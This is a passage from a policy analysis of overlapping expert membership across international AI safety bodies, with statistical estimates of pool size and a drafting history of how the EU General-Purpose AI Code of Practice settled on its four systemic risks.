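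The International AI Safety Report drew on many more employers, but its review was less separate from its writing than the long lists suggest. Five of the organisations that Bengio and colleagues thanked as civil society reviewers also employed a writer of the report: the Alan Turing Institute, Carnegie, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. The reviewers may have held quite different views from their colleagues among the writers, but an organisation provides less of an outside check on a text that its own employee helped to write.

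The contributor pages list employers but not the employers' funders. The funding complaint is aimed mainly at the 12 writers from think tanks and similar organisations, which often depend on grants. Even if every one of those organisations took money from Open Philanthropy, their staff would make up just over a third of the writers, so the complaint can't rest on the think tanks alone. Open Philanthropy's reach could be wider, because universities also accept philanthropic grants, and a grant may fund a researcher's salary even when the contributor list gives only the university.

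More than 1,000 experts applied for the 60 seats on the EU panel, a spokesman for the Technical University of Ostrava told Czech journalists, according to Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. Even so, some of the experts the Commission chose came from the same institutions. The University of Cambridge identified three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence among the 60. Three of these five, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, José Hernández-Orallo and Charlotte Stix, also had roles in the International AI Safety Report. Two other panel members work in the same faculty in Ostrava, and neither had a role in any of the other instruments, so a shared affiliation can also result from a quota for a small country.

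### Conflict-of-interest rules

The amount that the public can learn about members' interests varies even more than the spread of employers.

| Instrument | Who chose the people | What is public about their interests |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The Chair chose the writers; governments nominated the advisory panel | Employers |
| EU Code | The AI Office, from applicants | Biographies |
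| California report | Three co-leads whom the governor had asked | Employers |
| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposed, the General Assembly appointed | The panel's funders, but no individual declarations as of July 2026 |
| EU panel | The Commission, from applicants | Biographies and individual declarations of interest |

The EU panel has the most demanding rules. Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission requires experts to declare any interest that could compromise their independence, or reasonably appear to, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. Experts must update the declaration whenever their circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss those who don't comply. The Commission publishes the declarations and the experts' biographies in a single file.

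The regulation's explicit prohibition is narrower than the duty to declare. It covers jobs and contracts with AI providers during the two-year term, but not earlier employment or philanthropic grants. An expert whose institute depends on one donor might have to declare that funding under the general wording about reasonable perception, but that is a matter of judgement, and the text doesn't exclude anyone from membership for having such a grant. Most members receive no regular pay for serving. The Commission pays those it appoints to carry out particular tasks for the AI Office, so members otherwise rely on their usual employers and funders.

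The Commission also chose to manage conflicts of interest, which ICCL had said couldn't be done. The panel's secretariat identifies them, and the Commission can take them into account when it assigns work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the AI Act requires the AI Office to actively manage and prevent potential conflicts. Some members come from organisations with a known position on AI risk. For example, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) announced that its researcher Mantas Mazeika had joined. Under the rules, a strong view about AI is not a conflict, which is reasonable, since barring people with such views would leave few experts. The rules address financial dependence on AI providers but not the critics' worry about a shared outlook.

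The UN panel includes employees of AI companies, whom the EU rules would exclude. Candidates had to disclose conflicts to the UN, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report contained no individual declarations. They contrasted this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts members' disclosures in a searchable database. Even the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which keeps disclosures confidential, has a standing committee that reviews them. The UN panel's report named the funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund with roots in the technology industry) but gave no amounts or conditions.

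Tucker and colleagues wrote that the missing disclosures were "not evidence of capture". They also observed that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some of its best-known members. They didn't doubt those members' integrity, but they objected that the panel had not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers couldn't tell whether a subject was prominent because it mattered most or because of who sat on the panel. This is a better objection than an accusation of bias because the panel could answer it by publishing its method.

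### Disagreement among the members

The lists also include people whom a closed circle would probably have kept out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known sceptics of claims about catastrophic AI risk, and argue that society should treat AI as a normal technology. Both contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Other contributors include Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for auditing commercial facial-recognition systems for bias, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Nelson is on the same list of senior advisers as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could escape human control.

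The presence of sceptics is evidence that the circle does not admit only believers, but its weight depends on how much they could influence the text. Narayanan and Nelson were advisers, and Kapoor was one of 24 people in the 2026 writing group, which ranked below the lead writers, chapter leads and core writers. The scope of that edition no longer included bias and privacy, on which scholars of present harms have done much of their work. Sceptics can improve a chapter by objecting to weak evidence without having a say in which chapters are included.

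No single donor or school of thought could plausibly have picked the government nominees of countries as different as Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. But the nominees only advised, so they widened the group that saw the Report more than the group that decided what it covered.

The texts record disagreement on questions where a closed community would be expected to agree. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that experts differ on whether anyone can build artificial general intelligence, when it might arrive and how to define it. The 2026 edition of the Report treats a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. These passages are hard to reconcile with a group that had settled on an imminent catastrophe, and easier to reconcile with one that agreed on which uncertainties governments should worry about.

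### What a funding link can show

A grant doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because donors usually look for people who already hold views they like. Among the critics, Tucker and colleagues disclosed that the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation support their lab, and that Dignum had sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, but few people would dismiss their argument for that reason. In any case, the largest sponsors of the instruments are governments. The UK provides the Report's secretariat, and three states help to pay for the UN panel.

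The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is a rough test of how much the community depended on one donor. The fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, spent heavily on AI safety and related causes in 2022 and dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt later that year. Ahmed and co-authors found the community still thriving afterwards. If people had held these beliefs only because FTX paid them, some should have left. The test is weak because other donors, including Open Philanthropy, were still making grants.

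Donors could also have contributed to the overlap by paying some people to study catastrophic risk full time, while researchers with other concerns fit policy work around teaching or a job in industry. This would not require anyone to change their mind or any grant agreement to specify a conclusion. When governments looked for advisers in 2023, the people with finished papers and free time would have been disproportionately those the donors had supported. Testing this would require comparing the funding histories of the people governments chose with those of similarly qualified people they passed over. Such a comparison might be feasible for the UN and EU panels, which had large pools of applicants, if the names of unsuccessful candidates were available. For the Report, the Chair picked the writers, and there is no public list of the alternatives.

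## The view that a small field explains the overlap

A simpler explanation for the overlap is a shortage of specialists. Few people understand both how general-purpose models work and how governments make rules, so any two bodies that need both skills will ask some of the same people. On this view, the overlap can arise without a shared outlook, donor or plan, and is poor evidence of influence. Part of this explanation can be tested with arithmetic.

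### How many shared names chance would produce

The small-field explanation works best for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and the EU Code. The report lists 96 contributors, 13 people chaired or vice-chaired the Code's working groups, and five names are on both lists. Suppose that 300 people were qualified for either job and that both lists were drawn from them at random. The 96 contributors would make up 32% of the 300, so on average about four of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs would also be contributors to the report, and five would be unremarkable.

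The hypergeometric formula gives the probability of each possible number of shared names when nobody can be picked twice for the same list. For k shared names and a pool of N people, it is:

P(k) = C(96, k) × C(N − 96, 13 − k) ÷ C(N, 13)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The formula multiplies the number of ways to pick k Report contributors by the number of ways to fill the remaining places with other people, then divides by the number of possible groups of 13. With 300 people, the probability of exactly five shared names is 20%, and the probability of five or more is 41%.

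| Qualified people | Expected shared names | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.2 | 41% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.02% |

An overlap of five names is therefore ordinary in a pool of 300 people but has a one-in-200 chance in a pool of 1,000. Whether a small field explains the overlap depends on the pool's size, and the explanation fails somewhere between those two sizes.

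A small field explains the overlap among advisers and nominees better than the overlap among writers. Three of the five shared names came from the 31 people who chaired or wrote the 2025 Report. A random draw from a field of 300 people would include 1.3 of those 31 on average, and three or more about 14% of the time. If the field had 1,000 people, the draw would include three or more about 0.6% of the time.

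### Why a random draw is unrealistic

Nobody drew either list at random, and the real procedures could push the overlap in either direction.

Fame raises the chance of overlap. Almost any committee on AI risk would want Bengio, so he was more likely to be chosen than the others in a pool of 300. If one treats him as a certain choice for both lists and draws everyone else from a pool of 1,000, the chance of at least four more shared names is about 2%, compared with 0.5% for five or more if everyone is drawn at random. The choices also weren't independent. The interim edition of the Report was public before the AI Office announced the Code's chairs, and the AI Office was looking for experience, which work on the Report clearly provided.

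Other rules lower the expected overlap. Of the 96 contributors, 33 were nominees, including officials such as Juha Heikkilä of the AI Office, who could hardly have served as independent experts. One of the Code's four groups dealt with copyright law, in which few of the Report's contributors specialised. If these people could not realistically have been on both lists, the five shared names came from a smaller set of possible matches and are harder to explain as coincidence.

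The comparison was also chosen with hindsight, since the Code and the Report are the pair that stands out among the ten possible pairs of the five instruments. If the ten pairs were independent, there would be about a 5% chance of a one-in-200 result in at least one of them. Even a very low probability would show only that the lists were not random, which is already clear from the selection rules. It wouldn't distinguish a closed circle from a committee that kept choosing well-known people.

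### How many people were available

Applicant numbers are the most direct evidence of the pool's size. The UN had the most applicants, with more than 2,600 for 40 seats, or about 65 per seat. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the UN's telecommunications agency, its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed the candidates.

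The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) set narrower criteria for the EU panel, asking for a PhD or equivalent experience as well as relevant expertise and independence from AI providers. Applications were open from mid-June to 14 September 2025. According to the University of Hamburg (2026), more than 1,000 people applied, or about 17 for each place.

Neither figure measures how many people were qualified. Some applicants surely weren't, and some of the best-qualified people never applied, because of their jobs or because they doubted a seat was worth the time. But the figures make a pool of 300 look low, at least for the panels. Before the appointments, Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* described the applicants, who were known to number in the hundreds by then, as a strong pool.

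The panel's national quotas allow a limited test of the small-field view, because they leave only about a fifth of the seats open to experts from anywhere in the world. The European Commission lists 11 members from outside the EU and the European Economic Area, and four of them (36%) are shared members: Bengio, Miles Brundage, Maksym Andriushchenko and Adam Gleave. Of the other 49 members, nine (18%) are shared. Eleven seats are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that the Commission chose familiar names more often for the seats without a geographic limit, even though it had more people to choose from.

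The Code's pool is the hardest to judge, because the AI Office's announcements don't give the number of people who applied to be chairs or vice-chairs. The European Commission says more than 1,400 participants took part in the drafting, but that figure covers people and organisations with an interest in the text and doesn't show how many offered to lead a working group for nine months or more.

One can also use the overlap to estimate the size of the pool. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake. Here the first catch can be the 124 people who contributed to the two editions of the Report as advisers, nominees or in more senior roles. Each of the other four instruments includes five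 of these people, again leaving out reviewers.

| Second list | People | Shared with the Report | Implied pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code chairs and vice-chairs | 13 | 5 | About 320 |
| California authors | 23 | 5 | About 570 |
| UN panel | 40 | 5 | About 990 |
| EU panel | 60 | 5 | About 1,490 |

The UN and EU panels share only Bengio, which implies a pool of 2,400 people. These estimates are rough because each depends on a handful of names. A single pool of about 840 people would predict roughly two, three, six and nine shared names for the four lists, which is not very far from five each. Only the Code clearly differs from the prediction, with more than twice the expected number. A small field could therefore explain most of the overlap between the Report and the two panels, but it may not fully explain the Code's overlap.

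### A map of 200 papers

Co-authorship is another way to measure the field. In 2026 a group of doctoral students in the social sciences collected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and adding others from social media, forums, searches for prominent researchers, and four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students linked every pair of co-authors and gave less weight to links from papers with many authors, so that those papers wouldn't dominate the network.

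More than 95% of the authors were connected to one another through chains of co-authors. Fewer than 10% of the authors had listed different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of these people had moved between universities and industry in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published many papers but worked mainly with their own staff, and universities were more central in the network.

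The result is mixed evidence for the small-field view. A network of 1,815 authors is much larger than 300, and a random draw from it would, on average, give the Report and the Code fewer than one name in common. But many of those authors wrote only technical papers and may have had no interest in advising a government. The network also leaves out many of the economists, lawyers and officials who worked on the instruments.

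Readers of the first results objected mainly to the sample. One pointed out that MATS, a research fellowship programme, had contributed to about 185 papers, and that similar programmes would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500. Another noted that about 5,000 papers cite a single paper in the sample, and that the students had in effect mapped what one community regards as its canon. Fellowships also draw mentors from universities, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that a larger and less selective sample would be a useful check. They had decided against using citations because people cite work they criticise as well as work they agree with, whereas co-authors have publicly chosen to work together.

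All the complaints about size imply that the field is larger than the map shows. The method probably also overstates how closely connected the field is, because a search for prominent researchers' papers brings in their co-authors.

### The climate panel's connected core

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, has used experts in this way for much longer. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) used authors' CVs and joint publications to study the part of the 2014 Fifth Assessment Report that covers ways to limit climate change. The study found that American and British institutions had trained a dominant share of the authors, and that a small number of authors were far better connected than the rest. Corbera suggested that the shortage of authors trained in the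 global South may be a structural problem that the IPCC can't fix, because leading academic training is concentrated in particular institutions.

Two of the four co-authors, Hughes and Paterson, took the analysis further in 2017. *Narrowing the climate field* identified a core of 44 among the 279 people in the writing team, made up of the 20 with the highest betweenness and everyone whom the report cited more than 15 times. They conceded that these cut-offs were somewhat arbitrary. By the IPCC's own count, 73% of Fifth Assessment authors were new to its work, but only 32% of the core were. The 38 most cited authors accounted for 53% of citations to the team's own work, while 71 of their colleagues had no papers cited.

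Of the 44 people in the core, 34 had worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria or written a paper with someone who had, although only 19 of the 279 had ever worked there. The summary for policymakers is the part governments are most likely to read, and 53% of its authors were in this network.

Several of these findings don't fit a small field of fixed size, because serving on the panel helped to create the core. At the first authors' meeting, the organisers encouraged the writers to find gaps in the literature and publish research to fill them in time for the report to cite it. In one chapter, all the authors except the review editors then wrote a joint article. For four of the 17, it was their only work cited in the report. In the survey by Hughes and Paterson, 92% of the core were already working with others on research for the next assessment,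 compared with 46% of all respondents. These percentages are rough, because only 62 of the 275 people contacted replied.

Hughes and Paterson argued that core authors had "symbolic power", the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to define what something is. Experienced authors knew the procedure and one another, and some authors from the global South reported feeling alone in meetings where the most eminent people talked among themselves. Hughes and Paterson doubted that the IPCC merely assessed existing knowledge, since its authors were shaping the research they would later assess. They inferred this power from positions, citations and the survey, and did not trace how a core author changed a passage. Their evidence therefore concerns who could steer the report more than how anyone used that ability.

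The AI instruments are newer than the IPCC, but repeat service is already common. About 30% of the people on the 2026 Report's author list were newcomers. The IPCC reports 47% newcomers for the mitigation part of its Sixth Assessment, which had 278 experts from 65 countries. But the IPCC had more time for turnover, because its assessments are years apart, while the two editions of the AI Report came out about a year apart.

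If working on one report or code qualifies a person for the next, governments can keep calling on the same group even as the number of specialists grows. An overlap that began because specialists were scarce in 2023 could then continue after the shortage ended.

### Why size cannot decide between the explanations

A defender of Haas's theory can accept all of this arithmetic, because an epistemic community also consists of a limited number of recognised experts who meet often and write together, and so would produce the same overlap in the lists as a small field. A small field can also become an epistemic community, as people who keep reviewing one another's drafts come to share terms and standards of evidence. In one assessment, Hughes and Paterson found that authors with between three and ten cited works had, on average, about 50% more co-authors within the group after the team started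 work than before. More contact makes shared beliefs more likely, but the doctoral students who mapped AI safety thought their own network looked like something looser, a "trading zone" in which universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power while keeping their independence.

The size of the pool also depends on who counts as qualified, which is partly a judgement about what the problem is. A body that regards AI mainly as a question of labour law or children's rights would find plenty of experts who appear on none of these lists. When governments say that few people are qualified, they have already accepted a description of the subject, which the shared experts may have helped to supply. This is the most serious weakness of the small-field view as a complete explanation, but it doesn't refute the view, since dangerous capabilities are a real subject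 and a government that wants to test for them needs people who know how.

The way a person came to be on a list also does not determine what they did there. If a lottery had picked Bengio to chair both the Report and one of the Code's groups, he would have had the same chance to carry a phrase from one to the other. Even if the AI Office had chosen all 13 officers from the Report's contributors, they could have disagreed about everything.

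Evidence of influence has to come from the drafts and the comments on them. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) argued that a shared nationality between authors and governments can bias a report, and they examined governments' comments on the draft of the IPCC's latest summary for policymakers on mitigation. Government nominees also comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, so a similar study would be possible if the secretariat released those drafts and comments.

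## Where the EU Code's four risks came from

The EU Code has the fullest public drafting history of the six instruments, because the European Commission released three drafts before the final text. Under the Code, providers of the most advanced models must always assess four specified risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The three explanations of the overlap predict different things about this list. If the chairs brought a shared framing, the list should look like their earlier writing and unlike the law they were explaining. If they came from a closed circle, the list should leave out outsiders' concerns, and objections should have made little difference. If they were just the specialists the AI Office could find, the list should rest on sources that any other group of specialists would have used.

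The small-field explanation best accounts for the four categories, since each had a public source before the AI Office named the chairs in September 2024. The chairs had more freedom in deciding which risks to leave out and what companies must do about the rest.

### From six risks to four

The chairs and vice-chairs listed six risks in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024): cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research and development, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Signatories would have to treat all six as systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The chairs asked readers what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks to add, and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual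 intimate images.

Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed ten considerations for identifying systemic risks. Three come from the Act's definition. Four concern whether the harm happens quickly, cascades, is irreversible, or can be caused by a few people. The other three concern whether major international documents recognise the risk, whether a model provider can assess it, and whether anyone has shown that parts of it can be assessed. The chairs wrote that they had used these considerations to choose the listed risks. But they had published a list in November while still asking for criteria, so the considerations may partly justify choices they had already made.

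The December list had five entries because the chairs merged automated AI research into a category they renamed "loss of human oversight". They also tightened some definitions. For cyber offence, the November text had mentioned only capabilities such as finding vulnerabilities, and the chairs changed this to enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

In March 2025 the chairs cut the list to the present four, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported. They moved discrimination to an appendix of optional risks. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, keeps the four but now also requires providers to list other risks that could be systemic, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

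| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate category | Part of loss of control |
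| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Privacy | Example of a further risk | To consider | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual images | Open question | To consider | Optional | Example to draw on |

Working Group 2, on risk identification and assessment, drafted the taxonomy of risks. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the form for comments on the November text, assigns the taxonomy to that group alone and the rules for providers to groups 2, 3 and 4 together. Group 2's officers, Samwald, Ziosi and Zacherl, had no named role in the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and Privitera, who did, were in the group on technical mitigation. They could comment on the taxonomy, and their names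 are on the final chapter, but the survey gives them no formal responsibility for it.

### The lists that came first

Recital 110 of the AI Act is the most important predecessor of the Code's four risks. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and helps courts interpret it, but imposes no duties. The Act was already in force when the AI Office named the chairs, and Article 56 called for a code that would help identify the type and nature of systemic risks. Recital 110 gave the chairs a starting point by listing risks that international approaches had identified so far.

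Much of that list came from two texts from autumn 2023. The G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, and the governments at the Bletchley summit issued their declaration on 1 November. The recital's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The recital's passages on weapons, cyberattacks, self-replicating models, bias and disinformation closely follow the G7 code.

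| Risk | G7 code, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes | Biotechnology | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Self-replication, training other models | Issues of control | Model autonomy | Issues of control, self-replication, training other models |
| Manipulation | Disinformation | Disinformation | Persuasion | Disinformation |
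| Discrimination | Yes | Bias, as a general concern | No | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | As a general concern | No | Yes |

The wording of the November draft suggests that the chairs worked directly from the recital. Their description of CBRN risks follows its sequence of weapons development, design, acquisition and use. They also reused its wording when they described discrimination against "individuals, communities, or societies" and manipulation with risks to "democratic values and human rights". All six November categories have at least a rough counterpart in the recital, so the chairs did not need a shared member to supply them.

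The experts could still have played a part earlier. Bengio was advising the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce two months before the Bletchley summit, and his ideas could have reached the summit texts, then the EU's AI Act, and then the Code. But governments negotiated the summit texts and the EU's legislators negotiated the Act, so people well outside the chairs' circle had agreed to any framing that came back to the chairs this way.

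OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, resembles the final list even more closely than the recital does. Its four categories in December 2023 were cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, and each corresponds to one of the Code's specified risks. Autonomy is the loosest match, because the corresponding risk, loss of control, is an outcome rather than a model capability.

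The chairs openly used company frameworks. The explainer they published with the third draft cited the frameworks of nine companies, including OpenAI. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), quotes and criticises the explainer. According to the letter, the chairs argued that compliance would be easier with a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using".

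Even so, the chairs probably didn't copy OpenAI's list. Their first two lists included discrimination, which was not an OpenAI category. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025, but the chairs kept manipulation in the July text. At least five of the nine frameworks (Amazon's, Cohere's, Meta's, Microsoft's and xAI's) first appeared in February 2025, so they can't have been sources for the first draft. The company frameworks better explain which categories survived than where the categories came from.

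### What the chairs added

Of the four risks, manipulation changed most between the recital and the final Code. The recital covers disinformation. In November the chairs put persuasion and manipulation first but kept disinformation. By July they had dropped disinformation from the definition, along with election interference, which had been an example in both 2024 drafts. The final Code defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with a lot at stake, particularly over long exchanges in which people don't realise they are being influenced.

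Of the four risks, the chairs had the most room to define harmful manipulation, and the definition is still hard to apply. The companies that signed the Code later met in a taskforce run by the Commission. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce's third meeting discussed how a company should identify harmful manipulation scenarios.

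The chairs' catalogue of the sources of risk is a better sign that the experts brought ideas with them. In the November draft, the chairs separated a model's dangerous capabilities from its dangerous "propensities", or tendencies. The capabilities included cyber offence, weapons acquisition, self-replication, persuasion, long-horizon planning and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper that Bengio and Markus Anderljung co-wrote with 19 others, makes the same separation and lists nearly the same capabilities. The recital has no comparable list of capabilities, but it does mention access to tools, release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails. Those reappear in a third part of the chairs' catalogue, on the circumstances in which a model is used.

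The paper had been public for 18 months and was well known among people who test models, so Samwald's group could have used it without help from Bengio or Anderljung. By July the chairs had dropped "dangerous" from the headings and replaced "situational awareness" with "self-reasoning", but they had kept capabilities separate from propensities.

The International AI Safety Report had less visible influence on the Code. The Code is not organized by the Report's three risk categories, which are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the Report, "systemic" refers to the effects of widespread use, not of the most advanced capabilities, and all four of the Code's specified risks would fall under the other two categories. The closest parallel in the November draft is a distinction between intentional and unintentional risks, which the chairs left out when they rewrote that part of the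 taxonomy in December.

The Report's interim edition does have a documented role in the choice of risks. In the second draft, the chairs named four documents as examples of international recognition: the G7 code, the interim edition, an interim report by a UN advisory body and an OECD paper. They didn't mention there that Bengio had chaired the interim edition or that Privitera had been its lead writer. As in California, two of the drafters treated their own earlier work as outside support. But the G7 code already covered some version of all five risks on the December list, so leaving out the interim edition wouldn't have weakened the case for any of them.

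### Why discrimination became optional

The chairs' judgement had its largest effect on how the Code treated discrimination. The recital named this risk and two drafts required companies to assess it, but the chairs then made the assessment optional. They gave three reasons, two of which are matters of legal interpretation.

They argued that other rules deal better with such risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the draft as pointing to the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT replied that each covers only part of the problem:

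- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, and a company can build a system on a risky model without the system itself counting as high-risk.
- Regulators decide case by case whether a model falls under the GDPR.
- The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks applies only to platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and has no rules specific to fundamental rights.

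This is a convincing case that the coverage has gaps. The Code's procedure may not fill them, because it relies heavily on testing the model itself, and whether a model discriminates often depends on what someone uses it for.

In *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft, the AI platform Hugging Face raised that difficulty about discrimination and other categories. It also wrote that persuasion depends too much on context to evaluate meaningfully at the model level. If context is a reason to leave out discrimination, it is also a reason to leave out manipulation, which the chairs kept.

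The legal argument depends on the word "specific" in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Those are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, discrimination doesn't qualify because weaker models discriminate too. CDT objected that this reading adds a second test, because the rules already apply only to the most advanced models. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers, so at least one form of discrimination can increase with model size.

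The word is in the statute, and ignoring it would have invited a legal challenge. But weaker models can also help with cyberattacks and persuasion, so the reading only works if those risks grow much faster with capability than discrimination does. The chairs had quoted the same definition in full in December, when they kept discrimination on the list. The law did not change between December and March, so the reason for the move was either a new reading of the law or something outside the law.

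The third reason was that companies could comply more easily with a framework like those they already had. Signatories of the civil society letter answered that only one of the nine company frameworks set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. In their view, the chairs had adopted the companies' methods and, with them, their omissions.

### Who pressed for changes

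The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs also held workshops with model providers and met representatives of member states and the European Parliament. They did not publish what each group had asked for.

The providers had the most leverage because the Code is voluntary. After the third draft came out, *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version. The Commission could have imposed common rules if the Code had failed, but a code that few companies signed would still have been embarrassing. The list shrank while the chairs were trying to win these companies over, and the signatories of the civil society letter feared that the chairs were under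 "huge pressure" to minimise the Code. The providers' leverage is a plausible explanation for why discrimination was moved, though nobody has published a provider's request for it.

However, the chairs' third draft made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from independent external assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that signed the letter, welcomed this change. It also judged that the Code largely drew on companies' existing practices and voluntary commitments.

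Civil society groups wanted broader duties on discrimination from the start. CDT (2024), commenting on the first draft, asked the chairs to drop the limits "large-scale" and "illegal", partly because "large-scale" could leave small minorities unprotected. The chairs put both limits in the category's title in the December draft.

On 25 March 2025, the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act and representatives of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states in 2023, joined the dispute by writing to the Commission. According to the civil society letter, they rejected the narrow reading of systemic risk. The negotiators' letter is the best evidence that the chairs were interpreting the Act in a way its negotiators had not intended, although courts give more weight to the text than to what legislators write afterwards.

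The civil society letter had 16 signatories, including the children's rights group 5Rights, ARTICLE 19, The Future Society and David Evan Harris of Berkeley. Harris is one of the 33 shared members, though only as a reviewer. By signing, he publicly opposed a list that other shared members had helped to produce, so the 33 probably do not all have the same outlook.

The letter's signatories also cited the 2025 edition of the Report against the Code. They quoted it on harms that are "already well established", including biased outputs, privacy violations and non-consensual images, and argued that the Code's chairs were departing from an international consensus. Bengio, one of those chairs, had also chaired the Report. If he had wanted the Code to reflect the Report's account of risk, fundamental rights would probably have had a stronger place in it.

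Not every critic wanted the chairs to follow international opinion. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, Joanna Bryson (2025), who studies AI ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, called the principle that AI models are a global issue true but largely irrelevant, because EU law exists to protect people and markets in the EU.

The objections had some effect on the final text. In March the risks outside the core four had been for "potential consideration". In July Samwald and colleagues required companies to compile a list of possible risks, and named non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual images among the examples that companies must draw on. They also mentioned fundamental rights in the lists of capabilities and propensities, which the December draft had not done.

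However, they kept the filter that critics had attacked. A risk outside the four counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A company can therefore put discrimination on its list, analyse it and conclude that the risk needs no further work, which it can't do with any of the four.

This outcome gives the closed-circle view some support, since outsiders won changes around the four risks but never altered the four themselves. However, the largest companies also wanted a short list centred on these subjects, so the final text can't show whether the experts' priorities or the companies' interests prevailed.

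### Procedure, thresholds and definitions

The Act left the procedure much more open than the categories. Companies must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the Act is vague about what this means in practice. The chairs filled the gap with a sequence of steps in which a company identifies the risks, works out scenarios for each, tests the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards and reassesses if it isn't.

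The Code's procedure also had precedents. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the procedure's central document, the Safety and Security Framework, to the safety policies that companies already had. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish such policies and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. The chairs turned this promise into detailed requirements with deadlines. For example, a company must give the AI Office its framework within five business days of confirming it, and must review it at least every 12 months once the model is on the market.

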